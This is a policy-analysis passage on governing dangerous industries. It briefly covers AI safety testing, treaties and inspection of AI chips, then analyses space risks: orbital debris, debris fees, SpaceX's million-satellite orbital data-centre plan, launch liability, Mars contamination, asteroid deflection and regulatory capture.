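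In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A statute would be harder to undo. Congress could require testing, set penalties and give companies a right of appeal.

It could also separate the officials who test AI from those who buy or promote it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress decided that these jobs conflicted and, in 1974, gave regulation to a new agency. A similar separation might help with AI, since the task force supervising the Accord includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the dispute with Anthropic.

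A law needs someone who can enforce it, as the ban on charging for export licences showed. Many environmental laws offer a partial solution by letting citizens sue polluters or agencies that fail to do their duty. Congress could write a similar provision for AI, but the Constitution would still require each plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and a small increase in everyone's risk of extinction might not count as one.

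Treaties would bring in foreign governments, whose citizens bear most of the risk from an American deal. But a treaty needs a way to detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades. The 1963 nuclear test ban was much easier to check because other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away. But it did not bind countries that refused to sign, and France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

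The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, may be a better model for AI because it covers private companies. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and the American chemical industry supported it. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Large AI data centres are easy to find because they use a lot of electricity, but an inspector outside cannot tell whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a more dangerous one. An AI treaty would therefore have to let inspectors see what the chips were doing, and both the companies and their governments would have reasons to object.

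## Orbital debris, contamination and asteroids in the space industry

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space. Governments therefore had decades to prepare before companies came to dominate the industry. Like AI companies, space companies leave strangers to bear some of the harm they cause, have limits on their liability and work closely with the officials who regulate them. The dangers they create today are far smaller than those from AI companies, though two of them could in principle affect everyone.

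### How one collision leads to others

Satellites in low Earth orbit, up to 2,000 km above the ground, travel at more than 7 km a second. When two of them collide, they can break into thousands of fragments, each of which may destroy another satellite. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA warned in 1978 that such collisions could eventually sustain themselves, a process now known as Kessler syndrome. Air resistance clears debris from the lowest orbits within a few years, but this can take centuries in higher orbits.

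In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working one owned by the American company Iridium, 790 km up. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that the crash produced more than 2,300 trackable fragments, about 700 of which are still in orbit. The debris spread between altitudes of 200 and 1,700 km, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026). But the Chinese government had created more debris two years earlier, when it destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test. That test produced more than 3,500 pieces, and about 2,100 remain in orbit.

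The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted about 15,800 working satellites and 47,360 tracked objects in orbit in November 2026. It estimates that there are another 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm across, most of them too small to track but large enough to wreck a satellite. About two-thirds of working satellites belong to SpaceX's Starlink internet service (SIDC, *What floats around comes around*, 2026).

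Satellites avoid many collisions by manoeuvring, but they can't dodge everything as fragments multiply. Gopalan and Honnappa include this limit in a model of a single band of orbits. Above a certain launch rate, the tipping point, the band jumps from having little debris to having a lot. In one example, operators would then have to cut launches to 26% below the tipping point to return to the low-debris state. More reliable manoeuvres raise the tipping point, but they also raise the necessary cut to 39%. Debris also builds up with a delay, so its level can look fine for a while after the launch rate has become unsustainable.

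*An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) introduces a "CRASH Clock", which estimates how soon a serious collision would happen if all satellites stopped manoeuvring, for example because of a solar storm. The estimate fell from months in 2018 to days in 2025. A chain reaction of collisions would probably take decades, unlike the immediate one in the film *Gravity*.

Orbital debris threatens satellite services much more than it threatens human survival. A bad cascade of collisions could make weather forecasts worse, cut off internet users and make some orbits too dangerous to use. GPS satellites are less exposed because they orbit at about 20,200 km, far above the crowded region. The most plausible way debris could lead to something much worse is by disabling missile-warning satellites during a crisis, which might make a nuclear power think it was under attack. Even then, several other things would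 have to go wrong before humanity was at risk.

### Why operators launch too many satellites

Suppose one more satellite would earn its operator $2.1 million a year and cause $3 million a year of expected damage, spread evenly across all satellites. An operator that owns 1% of the satellites would bear only $30,000 of the damage, so it would launch, even though the total damage exceeds the earnings by $900,000 a year. An operator that owns two-thirds of the satellites would bear $2 million of the damage and gain only $100,000 a year from the launch. Starlink's size therefore gives SpaceX more reason to care about debris than a small operator has. SpaceX shares collision warnings with other operators for free and is moving many satellites to lower orbits, where there is less debris.

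*Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) calculates what operators would have to pay to account for the harm they do to each other. The best fee rises from about $14,900 per satellite per year in 2020 to $235,000 in 2040. For comparison, the average satellite made a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015. The fee would raise the industry's long-run value from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion, because operators would launch fewer satellites and lose fewer of them.

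Removing debris is a poor substitute for the fee. If operators accept a 0.1% annual chance of losing a satellite and a clean-up lowers that chance, they will launch more satellites until it returns to 0.1%. Even if someone removed half the debris every year for free, the industry would recover at most 9.5% of the value it loses because anyone can launch without paying. In some simulations, the clean-up slightly increased the losses.

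The estimates are rough, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. They used data from before the large constellations and assumed that there would be no runaway cascade and that half of all debris falls out of orbit each year. However, about 30% of the fragments from the 2009 collision were still in orbit 17 years later. This suggests that the right fee could be higher, although a fee based on large, profitable satellites may be too high for small ones.

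If the fee rose by 14% a year from 2020, it would now be about $33,000 per satellite per year. Starlink, with more than 11,000 satellites, would owe roughly $360 million a year, or about 3% of its 2025 revenue of $11.4 billion. The industry could afford this, and each country could collect the fee from its own operators. But countries would have to agree on the rate, or operators would move to wherever it was lowest. International debris guidelines have existed since 2002, and ESA notes that implementing them is still up to individual nations, operators and manufacturers.

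### A million data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio frequencies, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres for AI. It also asked the agency to waive its deployment deadlines and the bond that operators normally post (FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026)).

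The FCC approved part of the plan, called Starmind, on 25 November and deferred the rest (EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026)). SpaceX must launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and all of them by 2040, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

SpaceX may never build the whole system, and PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) describes scientists as sceptical. SpaceX has said each satellite would weigh 3 tonnes, so a million would weigh about 170 times as much as everything now in orbit. If each lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year, compared with the 4,434 satellites the whole world launched in 2025.

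Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculated how many satellites various constellations could maintain before their fragments began to multiply without limit. Starmind exceeds its critical size even if its orbit is otherwise empty and its satellites actively avoid collisions. The model considers growth over an infinite length of time and does not estimate how quickly the debris would build up. The number of satellites alone did not determine the results. Seven constellations passed the test, including a planned Starlink service with 15,000 satellites, while Eutelsat's plan for 528 satellites failed a milder version of it.

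Lewis complains that regulators usually assess the risk from one satellite instead of the whole constellation. If every satellite had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious collision during its time in orbit, each might look acceptable, but a fleet of a million would have about 1,000 collisions.

The FCC had used a better safeguard in January, when it approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites and reserved the power to pause deployment if debris risks exceeded set thresholds (Tom's Hardware, *FCC approves 7500 additional Starlink Gen2 satellites*). But Gopalan and Honnappa's model suggests that a threshold based on the amount of debris already in orbit could trigger a pause too late.

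Orbital data centres may also complicate any future agreement to slow AI development. Inspectors could visit a data centre in Texas and look at its chips, but they would have to rely on SpaceX to tell them what a computer 800 km above the ground was doing.

### Who pays when a rocket crashes

An American launch company must buy insurance against claims from the public. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the amount by estimating the largest loss that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening, up to $500 million. The government has promised to seek money from Congress to cover claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The company is responsible for anything beyond that. Congress created this scheme in 1988 and has renewed it several times.

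Suppose a rocket hits a city and does $2 billion of damage. The insurer pays $500 million, taxpayers pay $1.5 billion, and the company pays nothing beyond its premium. A precaution that halved the damage would save taxpayers $1 billion but the company nothing. The liability cap for nuclear plants has the same weakness. For rockets, the FAA partly makes up for it by reviewing the safety of a launch before licensing it. The government has never had to pay a claim under the scheme.

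Governments have a reason to be involved because, under the 1972 Liability Convention, the country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground in other countries, even if a private company built it. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over Canada, which claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million. For damage in orbit, a country pays only if it was at fault, and small fragments are hard to trace to their owners, as Rao and colleagues point out.

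The rules are much weaker for passengers. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a close call. The ban was meant to last eight years while the new industry gained experience, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently until January 2028. Companies must warn passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

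There is a reasonable case for the moratorium on passenger safety rules, because passengers are warned of the risk and can choose not to fly. The FAA still protects people under the flight path because they cannot refuse the risk. At worst, a launch accident might kill thousands of people, which would not threaten humanity's survival.

### Bringing something back from Mars

Planetary protection means keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and any alien organisms away from Earth. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to avoid harmful contamination in both directions. COSPAR, an international scientific committee, publishes detailed standards for cleaning spacecraft and containing samples, but these are not law.

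The Outer Space Treaty binds a private mission only through the government that supervises it. In the United States, the FAA reviews what a rocket will carry and licenses spacecraft to return to Earth. NASA has strict rules for its own missions and those it supports. But no agency has a clear mandate to supervise what a private company does once it reaches Mars.

Supervision also fails when the supervisor isn't told what is on board. In 2019 a private Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions in a dormant state. An American non-profit had put them in its payload without telling the lander's operator. This probably did no harm, since the Moon has no life to contaminate, but hiding organisms on a flight to Mars could ruin the search for life there.

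Spacecraft returning from Mars could endanger people by bringing back microbes. The chance of a disaster is probably tiny, because life on Mars may not exist, and if it does, it has not evolved to infect humans. Rocks from Mars, possibly with microbes inside, have also been landing on Earth for billions of years. But an organism that human immune systems could not recognise might be as dangerous as mirror bacteria, so contamination could in principle threaten humanity's survival.

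In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended keeping the chance of accidentally releasing a tiny Martian particle from a returned sample below one in a million. Most such releases would be harmless. But suppose a quarantine removed a one in a million chance of human extinction. If each life is valued at $1 million, the quarantine would be worth $8.2 billion to humanity but only $1 million to a company worth $1 trillion. The company would have a strong commercial reason to skip an expensive quarantine unless the law required one.

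A government might also neglect precautions against contamination. NASA promised to quarantine the Apollo 11 astronauts when they returned from the Moon in 1969. But the capsule's hatch had to be opened at sea before they put on protective suits, which could have let lunar dust into the Pacific. The historian Dagomar Degroot concluded in 2023 that officials knew the quarantine was unlikely to contain lunar microbes. NASA wasn't seeking a profit, but it was under pressure to meet President Kennedy's deadline and beat the Soviet Union.

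### Moving asteroids

An asteroid about 10 km wide hit Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out three-quarters of all species, including most dinosaurs. A large asteroid is the danger in this industry most clearly able to cause human extinction, but one is extremely unlikely to hit Earth naturally. Toby Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century.

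In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in *Nature* that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. An asteroid at least 1 km wide, big enough to endanger civilisation, hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a chance of about one in 5,000 per century. If the chance that someone would misuse a deflection system were higher than that, building one in advance would make people less safe. Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to keep looking for asteroids, but they wanted governments to wait before building a deflection system.

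Steering an asteroid into Earth is much harder than deflecting one away, however. Ignoring the details of the orbit, a spacecraft has to change an asteroid's speed by roughly 2 cm a second to make it miss Earth's centre by an extra 6,400 km ten years later. Bringing in an asteroid that would otherwise pass a million kilometres away takes about 3 metres a second, around 160 times as much, and the attacker must also aim it. Other countries would have years to notice. Nuclear missiles would be quicker and more accurate for a government that wanted to threaten an enemy.

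NASA tested asteroid deflection in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft, which SpaceX had launched, into the asteroid Dimorphos. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by about 3 mm a second. A 10 km asteroid would be about 300,000 times as heavy, so the same impact would have almost no effect on it. Nobody can currently deflect an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, and astronomers believe they have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size.

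Commercial mining would be another reason to practise moving asteroids. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, although nobody may claim an asteroid itself. Mining might be cheaper if a company first moved the asteroid closer to Earth, but that would require the same skills as aiming one at Earth. People who wanted to cause an impact could also plausibly claim to be mining.

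Companies are a long way from moving asteroids. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost more than $1 billion and brought back 121.6 grams of an asteroid in 2023. Two of the best-known mining start-ups, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, had run short of money and been sold by 2019. The first asteroids a company could move would probably be less than 10 metres wide, and most of a rock that size would break up in the atmosphere. Governments could allow companies to move small asteroids and forbid them to move large ones. They should also settle who would pay for a mistake, because it is unclear whether a redirected asteroid counts as a "space object" under the Liability Convention.

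### The comet deal in *Don't Look Up*

The 2021 film *Don't Look Up* contains a fictional deal that is useful for testing the law. Astronomers discover that a huge comet will hit Earth in about six months. The American president sends nuclear weapons to deflect it, then calls them back because a technology executive, one of her biggest donors, has found valuable minerals in it. His company tries to break up the comet and bring down the pieces, but the attempt fails and almost everyone dies.

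| Step in the film | Would American law allow it? |
|---|---|
| The donor spends a fortune on the president's election | Yes, through groups independent of the campaign |
| The donor gets private access to the president | Yes, but exchanging money for an official decision is bribery |
| The president cancels the deflection mission | Probably, because no law requires the government to deflect a comet |
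| The company keeps the minerals | Yes, under the 2015 law |
| The company uses an untested method without outside review | It needs a launch licence, which a friendly administration could grant |
| Other countries get no share | Probably, because the Outer Space Treaty sets no shares |

The bribery law would be a weak obstacle to a donor and a president who never openly discussed an exchange. The Supreme Court decided in 2016 that arranging a meeting for a benefactor is not in itself an official act, and in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for what they do in office.

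Oddly, international law is firmer about the rescue, the sensible part of the plan, than about the mining. The 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, with no exception for comets, though a government facing extinction would surely ignore it or get other countries to agree. None of this shows that a president would make such a deal, but the law mostly would not prevent it, so voters, Congress and the president's own judgment would have to.

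### Would a city on Mars protect humanity?

SpaceX argues that its business makes humanity safer. In its application for the data centres, it wrote that they would help with "ensuring humanity's multi-planetary future amongst the stars" (quoted in Forrester, 2026, *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites*). Elon Musk has long said that people should settle Mars so that a disaster on Earth cannot end the species.

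A city on Mars could survive a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth, because the journey takes months and would act as a quarantine. A profit-seeking company would normally have little reason to build such a city, but Musk can pursue it because no other shareholder can outvote him. His control as founder may therefore give humanity a benefit that ordinary investors would refuse to fund.

But a city on Mars would protect nobody until it could survive without supplies from Earth. Musk uses the same test and has suggested that passing it would take about a million people. They would need to make their own medicines, computer chips and spare parts on a planet with no breathable air. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Mars's gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX would focus on a city on the Moon first, because one on Mars would take more than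 20 years.

Shelters on Earth might provide much of the same protection as a Mars settlement, sooner and more cheaply. Even after a large asteroid impact, Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity. Shelters would be less useful against a hostile power or a pathogen that lasted for decades, so Mars has some advantages.

The value of a city on Mars also depends on which danger is largest. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the existential risk over the next century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI. A city on Mars could help a great deal against pandemics, but probably not against AI. According to a 2017 account in *Vanity Fair*, Musk told Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, that Mars would be a refuge if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 (Çelebi, 2026, in *SpaceX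 files FCC plans for a million satellite data center network*), so the company that plans to settle Mars now also develops AI, the technology most likely to make a refuge there useless.

A million survivors would be about 0.012% of people alive today, so the city would hardly reduce the loss for someone who cares only about people now living. Its value would come almost entirely from the generations who could descend from the survivors.

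A refuge could also make some people less careful. At the end of *Don't Look Up*, the president and the donor leave Earth in a private spaceship. An executive who expected to survive a disaster would have less to lose by risking one, so his break-even risk would rise. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would increase the danger of extinction by spreading the means to redirect asteroids and creating new rivals who might use them. Both these dangers and the benefits of settling space would come at a much later stage than anything SpaceX can do now.

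### A supplier its regulators need

SpaceX needs the government's permission to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. The government needs SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, launch military satellites and build a Moon lander. An agency that stopped SpaceX's launches over a safety problem could therefore delay the government's missions.

In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for breaking licence rules during two launches. Starlink alone now takes in that much in about half an hour. Musk threatened to sue and called for FAA head Mike Whitaker to resign. Whitaker left on the day Trump returned to office. Musk, the largest donor of the 2024 election, spent the next four months leading the president's effort to cut federal agencies. That role gave him influence over several agencies that regulate or pay his companies.

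The FCC's recent decisions are mixed evidence of regulatory capture. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, publicised the data-centre application on social media when the agency accepted it, and later praised the approval as "historic". The FCC (2026) also waived several requirements so that SpaceX could take over radio spectrum from EchoStar, though it set conditions on how SpaceX uses it. But in January the FCC limited SpaceX's second generation of Starlink to 15,000 satellites, about half of what the company wanted, and deferred a decision on the rest. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites, SpaceX Given Deployment Deadlines* reports that the agency had technical and safety concerns.

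A gap in the law may matter more than favouritism. Smith notes that the FCC considered Starmind's effects on the environment and astronomy outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX (2026) had argued that the federal law requiring environmental reviews did not apply. The company welcomed NASA's comments on collisions but dismissed objections from Viasat and Amazon as those of "would-be SpaceX competitors". Their rivalry with SpaceX is a good reason to check their claims but not to ignore them, because other satellite operators are also the first to be harmed by debris.

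In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk said SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that takes American astronauts to the space station, but took this back within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. NASA had tried to avoid depending on one company by also paying Boeing for a capsule, but Boeing's first crewed flight, in 2024, went so badly that two astronauts stayed on the station for nine months until SpaceX brought them home.
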